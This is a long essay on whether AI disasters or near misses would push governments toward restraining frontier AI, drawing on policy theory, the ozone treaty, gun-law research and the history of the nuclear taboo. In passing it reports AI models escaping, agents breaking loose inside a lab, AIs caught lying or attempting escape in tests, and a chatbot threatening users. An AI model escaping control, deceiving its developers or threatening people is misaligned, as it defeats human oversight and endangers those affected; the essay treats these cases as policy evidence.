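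Nearly three-quarters of the countries did report better policies in the second period, and their own disasters do not explain the improvement. The agreement may have helped. It was voluntary and carried no rewards or penalties, but it gave governments a common list of goals and a regular occasion to report on them. Officials may also like to report progress, whether or not policies have improved. If the improvement was real, it suggests that countries can raise their standards together without each first suffering a disaster of its own.

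### After a narrow escape

Several near misses could come before an AI disaster. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that near misses can make people less careful. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, to failure, or to a near miss in which only luck prevented failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and only the manager whose mission failed got a clearly different rating.

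In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. The danger felt smaller to them, though they did not necessarily think failure was less likely. This could be a serious problem for an AI company. After a model escapes and does little harm, the company's engineers may worry less about another escape, even if they still put the chance of one at 5%.

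How people see a near miss affects how cautious they are afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. People took more risk after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, but more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The Hugging Face attack did little harm but could have done much more, so a company's managers could see it either way. How they see it may affect their next decision more than any technical detail of the escape.

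Findings outside the laboratory are less consistent. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, reviews earlier work in which some farmers became more cautious after a close call and others took more risks. There is also some evidence that the caution wears off.

Actual harm can have a much longer effect. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes the "hot-stove effect", named after a cat that sits on a hot stove and never goes near one again, even when it is cold. People who lived through the Great Depression similarly took fewer financial risks afterwards. If governments reacted the same way, one AI disaster might make their restraint permanent.

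There are two reasons to doubt that restraint would last. The first is that avoidance depends on whether one learns what the avoided choice would have brought. A cat burned by a hot stove stays away partly because it never finds out that the stove has cooled. A country that stopped developing frontier AI, however, would constantly see what happened in countries that carried on. If they prospered without an accident, it would seem to be giving up more every year, though a disaster in one of them would reinforce the lesson. The second reason is that people who remember a disaster eventually retire, as those who lived through the Depression did. Their memories can sustain restraint for perhaps a generation, but after that it depends on whether someone has taught it to people who were not there.

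### Silence after a disaster

Much of the evidence that the reaction fades is about declining attention, but people also stop discussing a norm once they have internalised it. If hearings and headlines about an AI disaster stopped after ten years, that could be because everyone had forgotten the danger or because no serious person still proposed building the system that caused it.

The study by Nohrstedt and colleagues could also have been too short to catch the early growth of a norm. It covered eight years, while the norm in favour of women's suffrage took about eighty to reach its tipping point. But a norm needs people and organisations to carry it through the decades when few others care, and Project Impact lasted less than five years.

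We can tell forgetting from acceptance by looking at what officials did during the quiet years. When Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, few Americans were thinking about untested medicines, but Kelsey held the drug back anyway. She had the legal power to keep a product off the market. In most months of the 1990s, few Americans were thinking about floods, and the government kept selling cheap insurance for houses on floodplains. Officials in Washington who wanted fewer houses there mostly had to persuade local governments, which had other priorities.

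## The view that a disaster works only where a response is ready

The American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 both grew out of bills that were already before Congress when the disasters became news. Some people think this is why those disasters changed the law when most do not. In their view, a disaster makes a government want to act, and it adopts whatever proposal is already available. If no proposal is ready, the urge to act fades and the law stays the same.

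### Kingdon's model

The political scientist John Kingdon gave this idea its standard form in 1984, after interviewing more than 240 people involved in federal policy, mainly in health and transport. Kingdon thought that problems, proposals and politics run separately, like streams, and that any of them can come first. He borrowed from the "garbage can" model, a theory of how universities make decisions, in which people with favourite solutions go looking for problems. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain that he rejected the view that officials notice a problem, ask experts for options and then pick the best one.

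Officials have time for only a few of the many bad conditions they could worry about. A focusing event can make one of them a higher priority, but Kingdon thought the attention may not last unless the event confirms something "already in the back of people's minds".

Proposals develop much more slowly. Researchers, congressional staff and lobbyists try them out over lunch, in articles and at hearings, and trim them until they look workable and affordable. This can take years, and the people doing it often have some other problem in mind. Political conditions change separately, through elections and shifts in the public mood, and a new government may quickly adopt a proposal the last one refused for a decade.

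A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Somebody has to connect the three, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. A policy entrepreneur wants a government to adopt a particular measure, while a norm entrepreneur like Dunant wants to change what people think is right, though one person can do both. According to Cairney and Zahariadis, most windows close before anyone uses them.

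Timing explains much of this. If a legislature pays attention to AI for three months after a disaster, and a workable licensing scheme takes two years to draft, a team that starts right after the disaster will finish 21 months after attention has moved on. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues say in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* that entrepreneurs need to have a solution available before they draw attention to the problem. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention may last only when officials know that a solution exists. If so, some of the boredom in Downs's cycle arises because legislators have no proposal to vote on.

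### When something is missing

A government will not adopt a policy if the problem, the proposal or the political support is missing, as Mucciaroni explains in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*. Suppose an AI system causes a week-long blackout. If investigators blame the grid operator, the government has no AI problem to solve and won't take up a bill to license AI companies. If everyone blames the AI system but nobody has drafted a bill, the government will hold hearings and perhaps appoint a commission. If a bill exists but the ruling party won office by promising to leave AI companies alone, the bill's supporters may have to wait for an election, and by then voters may be worried about something else.

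A government with no suitable proposal may also adopt an unsuitable one. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of the American invasion of Iraq after September 11. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some members of the US government already wanted to overthrow its rulers and used the opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians could similarly use a small disaster, caused by a fairly weak AI system, to ban the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), but only if those politicians were ready beforehand.

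Opponents of restraint would also have a response ready. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might ask for permission to go faster so that they could build better defences. Preparation helps whichever side has done it, and the companies can afford to employ many people to prepare.

How much a disaster or a prepared proposal helps depends on whether the streams are separate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a good proposal is ready and a 20% chance that the politics are favourable. If a disaster changes neither, the chance of having both is 10%. Kingdon saw only "hints of connection" between the streams, but Mucciaroni thinks they are more closely linked, since worsening problems can turn voters against a government and make costly solutions look attractive. If the disaster raised the chance of favourable politics to 60%, the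 chance of having both would be 30%. Making sure that a proposal was ready would raise the chance of having both from 10% to 20% in the first case and from 30% to 60% in the second, so Mucciaroni's criticism gives people who want restraint more reason to prepare.

### Conditions for an international agreement

Kingdon studied a single government, but restraint on frontier AI would need several to agree. A version of his idea that applies to international agreements has five conditions. Governments should already trust an institution that has enough technical knowledge to help draft a treaty. The cause of the disaster should be clear, and the harm should cross borders. The main governments should have compatible interests, and a workable solution should be available.

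Accidents at nuclear power plants fit this list fairly well. Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders and led to two treaties within months, while Three Mile Island's damage stayed within the United States and led to no treaties. COVID-19 is a harder case. The World Health Organization already existed and the harm reached every country, but governments disputed the virus's origin and competed for vaccines. They adopted a pandemic treaty in 2025 after more than three years of talks, but it has no direct means of enforcement and the United States is not part of it.

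### The ozone treaty

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best example of an agreement that followed a warning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so the forecast was alarming. The chemical industry resisted controls for a decade, although the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978.

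An institution was in place well before the crisis. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes how an international research plan led to a 1981 decision to draft a convention, which governments adopted in Vienna in March 1985. The convention provided for research and monitoring but contained no controls. At the last moment, the United States and its allies introduced a separate resolution authorising the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) to reopen negotiations and aim for a binding protocol by 1987. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), which draws on the American negotiator Richard Benedick's account, says that European industry opposed the resolution and that many governments had little enthusiasm for it.

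Two months later, scientists reported in *Nature* that a hole had opened in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks* says that the Vienna resolution allowed governments to act immediately. But governments had set the deadline before the public heard of the hole. The discovery probably helped them meet it, since the talks had stalled, but it cannot be why they were negotiating.

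The harm from CFCs crossed borders because they mix through the whole atmosphere. A leaking refrigerator in Ohio can thin the ozone over New Zealand. But most of the harm was still to come, and nobody could identify a particular person the ozone hole had killed. The hole was therefore a warning, and much less like an AI disaster than the elixir was.

The case fits least well on attribution. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) says the 1985 report found that CFCs were to blame, but *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023) says governments acted before the scientific proof was conclusive. Enough governments accepted the explanation to sign a treaty, but "clear attribution" somewhat overstates how settled the science was.

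Political support was not guaranteed either, because Ronald Reagan's administration generally disliked regulation. Documents in the National Security Archive show that the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped win over the cabinet, and that Reagan gave handwritten guidance on the negotiations. Abroad, UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, acted as a policy entrepreneur and pressed governments to compromise. Formal talks began in December 1986 and ended with the treaty nine months later.

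The solution was partly ready. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had stopped opposing controls because it saw a profitable market in substitutes, although many of these still needed years of testing. Diplomats also had a workable treaty design, with moderate initial cuts that governments could tighten later and trade restrictions on countries that stayed out.

Kingdon's model describes how governments adopt policies, so it can't explain why the Montreal Protocol has lasted. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, and countries have phased out about 98% of the chemicals it controls, compared with 1990 levels. The treaty also survived cheating in the 2010s. Scientists detected unexpected emissions of a banned CFC and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government did not defend the producers, and the emissions fell again.

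But the substitutes made this restraint much easier. A country that gave up CFCs could still have refrigerators, and DuPont could sell it the replacement chemicals. A country that gives up frontier AI has no obvious substitute, unless safer systems turn out to do most of the same tasks.

### Who recognises a warning

Some campaigners go further and argue that an event warns only people who already have some idea of the danger. Holly Elmore, founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, makes this argument in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025). She imagines an AI system that runs intensive care machines and decides to kill the patients to minimise costs and suffering. Several thousand die, but the news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power outage and another a bad firmware update. By the time investigators find the real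 cause, many people have lost interest or settled on another explanation.

Elmore thinks a warning shot works only if people already know that such an event would confirm the danger, can recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next. ChatGPT worked as a warning shot for her. She knew enough about linguistics to have a sense of how hard conversation would be for a machine, so when she saw one do it, she changed her mind about how soon AI might become dangerous. She left her job and started PauseAI US some months later, while millions of other people used the same chatbot and did nothing similar.

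The essayist Gwern made a related point about Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. He writes in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Since nothing terrible has happened yet, one person can see a warning where another sees a bug that Microsoft will soon fix. Someone who promises to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot therefore has not said what would convince them. Sydney's threats became a joke because it had no way to carry them out, which fits what Tinsley and colleagues found about near misses.

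Gwern's argument is much weaker for a real disaster, because few people would laugh at a thousand deaths. Elmore's hospital example involves mass death, but its causes are unusually hard to determine. In another disaster, a developer might admit responsibility within days, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

People can also react strongly without much preparation. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of the Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched in October 1957. Most Americans had been only vaguely aware of Soviet advances in bombs and missiles, and the American admiral Rawson Bennett dismissed the satellite as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch", but the public was frightened anyway. A rough idea of the Soviet threat was evidently enough to cause alarm. It did not suggest restraint, however, and the United States responded by joining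 a space race.

People's existing beliefs may therefore affect what they decide to do about a disaster more than whether it alarms them. After an AI disaster, a person who thinks the main danger is terrorists may want better security, and one who fears a foreign rival may want faster development. Only someone who already suspects that frontier AI is itself too dangerous to build is likely to want companies to stop. Officials could prepare more specifically, by learning in advance which events would be signs of danger. If an intelligence agency told a president in March that a model copying itself to outside computers would be a serious sign of danger, the president would know what to make of such a report in September. *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”*, an interview from the Institute for Security and Technology, presents a framework for tracking such signs and explaining them to policymakers.

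### What would refute the view

Mucciaroni says that Kingdon's model as a whole cannot be falsified. Nobody can imagine a government adopting a policy when no one in power saw a problem and political conditions were against it. One can always explain a law's passage by saying that the window was open, or its failure by saying that something was missing. He also thinks the model explains when policies change better than why, because it leaves out slower influences such as institutions and political traditions.

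The five conditions are more specific, but they come from a few well-known crises that people already tended to compare with AI. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so half a dozen cases are too few to show which conditions matter. The people grading the cases also know how each one ended. The ozone talks succeeded in 1987 despite inconclusive science, unfinished substitutes and Reagan's dislike of regulation. If the talks had collapsed, a historian could have blamed those same obstacles.

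The claim that a disaster works *only* where a response is ready would be disproved by a lasting rule that nobody had drafted before the disaster. The 1938 drug law is close to such a case, since Congress added its section on new drugs because of the elixir. Supporters can reply that the section passed because it was added to an older bill. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim much weaker, since most legislatures have some partly relevant bill waiting at any time.

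To make this view testable, its proponents would have to say in advance what counts as a ready response. A fair standard would require a written proposal, made before the disaster, to restrict the activity that later went wrong, and an institution able to adopt or negotiate it. For a treaty on frontier AI, the institution seems to be missing at the end of 2026, because no international body has a mandate to negotiate limits like the one UNEP had for CFCs. If an AI disaster happened in 2027 and the main AI powers nevertheless agreed on limits that still held in 2047, the view would be wrong.

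## The view that waiting for a disaster is a mistake

People who prepare for an AI disaster still assume that it will come in time and make governments want to restrain AI. Others think nobody should count on either. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

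One can agree with Miotti and still expect a disaster to change politics. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) reports that many researchers think harmful incidents or near misses will be necessary before governments accept strict and costly rules, but adds that this does not weaken the case for prevention.

There are three arguments against waiting for a disaster: it may come too late or never, governments may respond to it by wanting more AI, and restraint may not require it.

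### Too late, or never

If a treaty takes three years to negotiate and a dangerous system is two years away, negotiations prompted by a disaster tomorrow would finish a year too late. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes this point about a possible future in which AI systems do AI research and progress suddenly speeds up. Legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up, so a government that began only when such systems arrived would not have the safeguards in time.

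How long it is safe to wait depends on the response needed. A government can order a company to switch off a data centre within a day, but durable restraint probably needs an agreement that binds rivals, which takes much longer. News of the event may also be slow to get out. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, say that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, about two months before the company admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

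There may also be no warning. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy attempt to seize power that people could stop and learn from. Weaker systems do make clumsy attempts, but these look harmless because the systems are weak. They point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. They also recall that around 2010 some people expected the world to take notice if anyone caught an AI lying to its creators or trying to escape. Researchers have since seen both, mostly in laboratory tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response as a collective shrug.

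*Preparing for a warning shot* is more hopeful. Early arguments about AI safety often assumed that a situation that seemed fine would very quickly become impossible to recover from. That assumption now looks weaker, partly because AI systems are much better at some tasks than at others. A system that could hack well enough to do serious damage might be bad at hiding what it had done. This makes a useful warning more likely, but does not guarantee one.

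Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI developers would learn much from a disaster. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers worked out the probable causes and changed the spacecraft, because they understood its parts. AI developers cannot trace a model's bad behaviour to a part, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. This is a good reason to doubt that a disaster would make AI safe, but a weaker one to doubt that it would lead to restraint. Governments can stop a company from building something without knowing why it failed, and the company's inability to explain the failure might even help persuade them to act.

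### Grading possible disasters

Some people who want to halt frontier AI development have tried to predict which disasters would lead governments to halt it. They use eight criteria, seven of which depend on the event itself. The table applies them to an AI-assisted pandemic and an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure such as power or water supplies.

| Criterion | Question | Pandemic | Attack on infrastructure |
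|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Could it plausibly happen? | Uncertain | Pass |
| Timely | Would it leave time to act? | Uncertain | Pass |
| Visceral | Would people feel its effects? | Pass | Pass |
| Sudden | Would it happen within a short time? | Pass | Uncertain |
| Unexpected | Would it surprise people enough to change their minds? | Pass | Uncertain |
| Attribution | Would people blame AI? | Fail | Probably pass |
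| Backlash | Would they want less AI as a result? | Fail | Probably fail |
| Response available | Is a proposal ready, with people to promote it? | Depends on preparation | Depends on preparation |

A pandemic would shock people, but investigators would have to show that somebody caused it and then that AI had substantially helped them. Scientists have not settled where COVID-19 came from, or even where the 1918 influenza began. An AI company's records might contain the evidence, but the company may not have kept them and would have an obvious reason not to look. A severe pandemic could also keep governments busy for years while AI development continued. And since researchers would be using AI to look for treatments, many people would probably see the pandemic as a reason to build more AI.

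Attribution is easier for an attack on infrastructure. Attackers now use AI so widely that it would almost certainly play some part, and investigators can sometimes recognise its use by the speed of the attack. The public's reaction would depend on how far the attack disrupted daily life. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. A 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States, did no physical damage, but the company stopped pumping, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became directly involved.

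People may also get used to such attacks if they grow worse gradually. Elmore similarly expects that after any confusing event in which AI is a suspected cause, people will worry less when they hear of the next one.

Even a severe attack might not turn people against AI. In 2025 Anthropic found that hackers had used its model Claude to carry out most of a hacking campaign. The company argued that such models should still be developed because the same abilities are crucial for defence. If the attacker were a foreign government, people would direct much of their anger at that government instead of at AI. The argument for AI defences might lose its appeal if the defences kept failing, but that would take more than one attack.

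The paper that proposed the eight criteria concludes that quite plausibly no warning shot will lead to an adequate response. The criteria are useful, but they make success look harder than it is. An event that meets one criterion is often more likely to meet others, since an event that kills many people is both more visceral and harder to get used to. If the chances were independent, an event with a 70% chance of meeting each criterion would have only a 6% chance of meeting all eight. History also suggests that a disaster can lead to change without meeting every criterion. Thalidomide changed American law even though it harmed children over several years, mostly in other countries. The ozone hole also prompted action, though it had no visible victims.

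### When a disaster is a reason for more AI

If governments do react, they may speed up AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist tricking a chatbot into helping with a weapon. The developer then argues that the trick worked only because the model was too stupid to notice it, so the solution is a more intelligent model.

Competition could have the same effect. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do all human intellectual work. The winner gets a prize worth V and pays a cost I. The system is safe with probability π, and if it is unsafe, each side suffers a catastrophe costing D. If the loser gets none of the prize, the two sides can expect:

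- leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: −(1 − π)D

Both sides suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it, so the harm from it, D, cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how large D is.

Suppose the prize is worth 12, deploying costs 9, each side would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and the system has a 90% chance of being safe. The leader can expect to lose 8.2 and the follower 10. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. If a warning shot then persuades both that they would lose 200 in a catastrophe, the expected losses rise to 18.2 and 20, but the advantage of leading is still 1.8.

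The warning can even speed up the race if each side trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose each thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80%. If a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, going first reduces the harm each side expects from 20 to 10. If it would do 200, going first reduces the expected harm from 40 to 20, so the reason to hurry is twice as strong.

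Tan concludes that a warning shot will not slow the race unless it leads governments to penalize developers for deploying an unsafe system or to make the winner share the prize.

I doubt the model supports quite so strong a conclusion. A disaster could change people's estimate of π as well as D. If both sides in the example came to think that any such system had only a 70% chance of being safe, the prize would be worth 8.4 on average, less than the deployment cost of 9, and neither would want to lead. The model also assumes that the race has already started and that if one side doesn't deploy, the other will. Tan cites a different model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides can still choose whether to race. In that model, cooperation is stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first, so a frightening enough warning could help.

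### Mass shootings and state gun laws

American gun laws are better evidence than a model is that a shock can push policy in either direction. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019; published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2020) examined 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws in the 50 states between 1990 and 2014. It counted shootings that killed at least four people, leaving out gang and drug violence and most killings within families, and compared how much legislation changed in states with and without a shooting. Which state has a shooting in a given year is largely a matter of chance, so the difference is probably an effect of the shooting.

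In the year after a mass shooting, legislators introduced about 15% more gun bills, or 2.4 more in an average state. When Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions rose by 115%, while there was no significant change under Democrats. Overall, there was no significant increase in laws tightening restrictions.

The Republican legislators may have been sincere. After the shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School, Florida let teachers carry guns in schools, which a Republican representative said "allows the good guys to stop the bad". Someone who believes that armed citizens prevent murders can reasonably see a massacre as a reason to arm more of them. Similarly, someone who believes that AI can defend against AI attacks can see such an attack as a reason to build more AI.

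*Sticking to One's Guns* (Yousaf, 2021) found that Republicans lost 1.7 percentage points of the vote in counties where mass shootings happened. A disaster can therefore turn some voters against a party even as that party passes the laws it already wanted.

The study has limits. Two people read a summary of each law to judge whether it loosened or tightened restrictions, and they agreed only 52% of the time. The researchers used only the laws on which both readers saw the same clear direction, which left 37% of the total. Their method also cannot detect an effect on the whole country at once. After shootings that killed ten or more people, laws tightening restrictions did increase, under both parties. That result comes from only 11 cases in which a state had such a shooting in a given year, but a very large AI disaster might still push politicians of all parties toward restraint.

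Campaigners can also get better at using these events. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected supporters of gun control to be better informed after future shootings, and ready with specific policies. Opponents had also organised, and more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states had passed resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions, an example of a law without a shared norm behind it.

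### Persuading people beforehand

The most optimistic reason not to wait is that people can understand the danger without a disaster. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger makes this argument in the 2026 essay *Warning Shots: A Theory*. Concern about AI has grown over the past fifteen years, and Krueger says it has grown very quickly since the start of 2026. In his view, most people who are not worried have not paid attention or do not understand the situation. Job losses could also turn voters against AI without a catastrophe.

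Krueger's main argument is that people compare AI with the wrong dangers. Politicians could usually risk waiting for a disaster because it was unlikely to kill them. A single AI incident could kill everyone, so leaders who understood this would treat AI like a possible war with a rival power. His best historical comparison is nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments recognised before anyone had exploded one.

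The comparison shows that governments can take a danger seriously before they see it, but fear alone does not determine whether they hold back or try to develop the technology first. In this case, they responded by building the bomb. After the war, as Krueger acknowledges, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but could not agree on the details.

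One reader objected in the comments on the essay that most people's beliefs are emotional and change when something visceral happens, while abstract predictions rarely move them. But the reader thought the experience need not be real, and suggested detailed scenarios, films or even a video game. Sean Lawson (2026) argues in *The Day After 2* that people in American cybersecurity policy have described imaginary catastrophes for thirty years in the hope of persuading Washington to act, and that it has not worked, which is a reason to doubt the reader's suggestion.

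Another commenter agreed with Krueger that opinion could shift quickly, and linked to *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, an essay arguing that Americans already dislike AI and should elect a president who shares their concern. But people can dislike something without caring much about it. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire calls AI deeply unpopular but notes that it does not appear in Gallup's latest poll of the issues Americans consider most important. He still expects AI to be the biggest issue of the 2028 election.

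Warnings from experts may not close that gap. In 2023 the heads of several AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and newspapers around the world reported it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that such warnings raised public interest, and argues that talking about extinction will not build the popular movement that restraint needs.

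Legislators may be easier to reach than the public. An opinion article in The Spectator Australia reports that the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligent AI in one January, including on whether to seek an international moratorium. Debates require little commitment, however, and according to the article, the British government had not caught up. Biologists have at times held back their own research without a disaster, so such restraint is possible. But persuading a profession to pause is much easier than persuading competing companies and armies.

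### Where the four views disagree

One disagreement is over whether the disaster itself creates the norm or later campaigning does. If the disaster matters more, larger disasters should lead to stronger restraint, and moral disapproval should appear soon after them. If campaigning matters more, two similar disasters could have very different results, and a norm might take decades to form.

People also disagree about whether restraint lasts after public attention fades. Laws passed in the first year after a disaster cannot settle this, because even people who expect the reaction to fade would expect some laws at first.

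The executive who spoke to Russell thought governments would not act without a disaster, but Krueger thinks they could. A single clear case of lasting restraint without a disaster would show that governments don't always need one to act, though persuading them to restrain AI could still be very hard.

The last disagreement is over whether rivals would comply. Some hope that a shared shock would let competitors stop together, but Tan expects each to keep racing for fear of the other. The American drug laws are little help on this question. Weapons that one side could have used while the other held back are more useful cases.

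## Whether Hiroshima created the nuclear taboo

The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the example people most often give of a catastrophe that led to restraint. Two American bombs destroyed the cities in August 1945, and this seems a natural explanation for why no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since.

Hiroshima did not immediately turn most Americans against nuclear weapons. About two weeks after the bombings, Gallup found that 85% approved of them and 10% disapproved. Japan had just surrendered, and people credited the bomb with ending the war. In another 1945 poll, 5% thought the United States should not have used any atomic bombs, while 23% wished it had quickly dropped many more before Japan surrendered.

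Most officials didn't think they had crossed a moral line either. In March, American planes had killed 80,000 to 100,000 people in one night by firebombing Tokyo, at least as many as died immediately at Hiroshima. According to Tannenwald, who wrote the standard account of the taboo, the only early protests came from pacifists, a few church leaders and some of the atomic scientists. She thinks the taboo grew over the next two decades, mostly against the wishes of the US government. She attributes it mainly to a grassroots movement, Cold War rivalry, and pressure from states without the bomb.

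### Truman and Korea

The bombing seems to have affected President Truman, who ordered it. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, he saw reports and photographs of the damage and halted further atomic attacks. He told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he gave custody of the bombs to a civilian agency instead of the armed forces, and he later defended this by saying that the bomb was used "to wipe out women and children and unarmed people". But he also began a huge expansion of the US nuclear arsenal and made it the centre of the country's defence strategy.

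Meanwhile, opponents of the bomb could work through the new United Nations. Its first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons. In 1948 another UN commission defined "weapons of mass destruction", a category that grouped atomic bombs with poison gas and germ weapons. American officials had feared the comparison with gas ever since reports of radiation deaths began arriving from Japan. Armies had mostly refrained from using gas in the Second World War, and if people came to see the bomb as a kind of poison, they might expect the same restraint. The War Department played down the evidence of radiation sickness, apparently for this reason.

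The Korean War was the first real test of nuclear restraint. When Chinese troops drove back the American-led forces in late 1950, Truman told reporters that his government had always had the bomb under active consideration, and the British prime minister flew to Washington in alarm. Truman had several practical reasons not to use it. The United States had only a few hundred bombs and wanted them for a possible war in Europe. Korea offered few suitable targets, and the Soviet Union, which had tested its own bomb in 1949, might have joined the war. By Tannenwald's account, Truman also recoiled at the thought of using the bomb again. All these motives favored restraint, so historians can't easily say which was decisive.

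Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, was much more willing to treat nuclear weapons as ordinary. That October his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that the government must somehow "manage to remove the taboo" on using them. This is probably the best evidence that the taboo was more than campaigners' rhetoric, because Dulles did not share it and had no reason to invent it in a secret meeting.

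He spent the next few years trying to get rid of it. The government adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons as available for use like other munitions, and it shipped many small ones to Europe. In December 1954, NATO let its commanders base their plans on using nuclear weapons promptly, even if the attacker had not used them. Dulles argued publicly that the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons was false. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also worried that the United States had set a precedent by fighting in Korea without the bomb.

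Eight years after Hiroshima, the US government was working hard to prevent a norm of restraint. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the bombing itself created one, though the stigma was already strong enough for Dulles to find it a nuisance.

### Castle Bravo and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test codenamed Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT, but the actual yield was about 15 million, roughly a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the danger zone the US government had announced. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

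In Japan the news caused a panic about contaminated tuna. A petition against hydrogen bombs that residents of one Tokyo district started had collected more than 30 million signatures by late 1955, equal to about a third of the population.

Fear of fallout spread well beyond Japan. By July 1953 scientists had found strontium-90, a radioactive substance that can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products. Further American and Soviet tests produced more of it, and parents who had never worried much about nuclear war began to worry about their children's milk. Tannenwald says that fallout prompted the largest protests of the period. Scientists and peace groups explained the long-term effects of radiation, and in 1957 the physician Albert Schweitzer broadcast appeals for an end to testing. New organisations held marches in the United States, Britain and elsewhere, and some protesters sailed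 into the test zones.

She argues that this movement changed how people saw nuclear weapons, from very large explosives to something closer to chemical or biological weapons. By the mid-1950s most Americans told pollsters that their country should not use nuclear weapons first.

Eisenhower and Dulles gave way to world opinion without changing their own minds. In May 1957 Dulles said that world opinion was not yet ready for nuclear weapons in local conflicts, and that a country using them would look as ruthless as Germany once had. In August 1958, when advisers reported enthusiastically on recent weapons tests, Eisenhower replied that the new bombs were tremendously powerful but not as powerful "as is world opinion today".

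The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing later that year. The pause lasted until 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed and the United States followed. In August 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments, the three countries finally signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Governments had never before banned the testing of a weapon, and Tannenwald thinks this helped to set nuclear weapons apart from all others.

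The treaty was not signed until nine years after the accident, and it still allowed underground tests. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing it. People had mainly feared the fallout, and once it declined, many of them stopped protesting. Like the American drug law of 1962, the treaty lasted but dealt with only part of the danger.

### Pressure from Moscow and from states without the bomb

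The movement had help from the Soviet Union, which insincerely proposed banning the use of nuclear weapons throughout the 1940s and 1950s while it built its own. It had the larger conventional army, so a ban would have restricted the United States more. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council launched a petition against the bomb, and 500 million people signed it. American officials had good reason to call all this propaganda, but they still felt obliged to attend disarmament talks and defend their weapons in public. Tannenwald argues that even cynical talks strengthened the belief that nuclear weapons were illegitimate.

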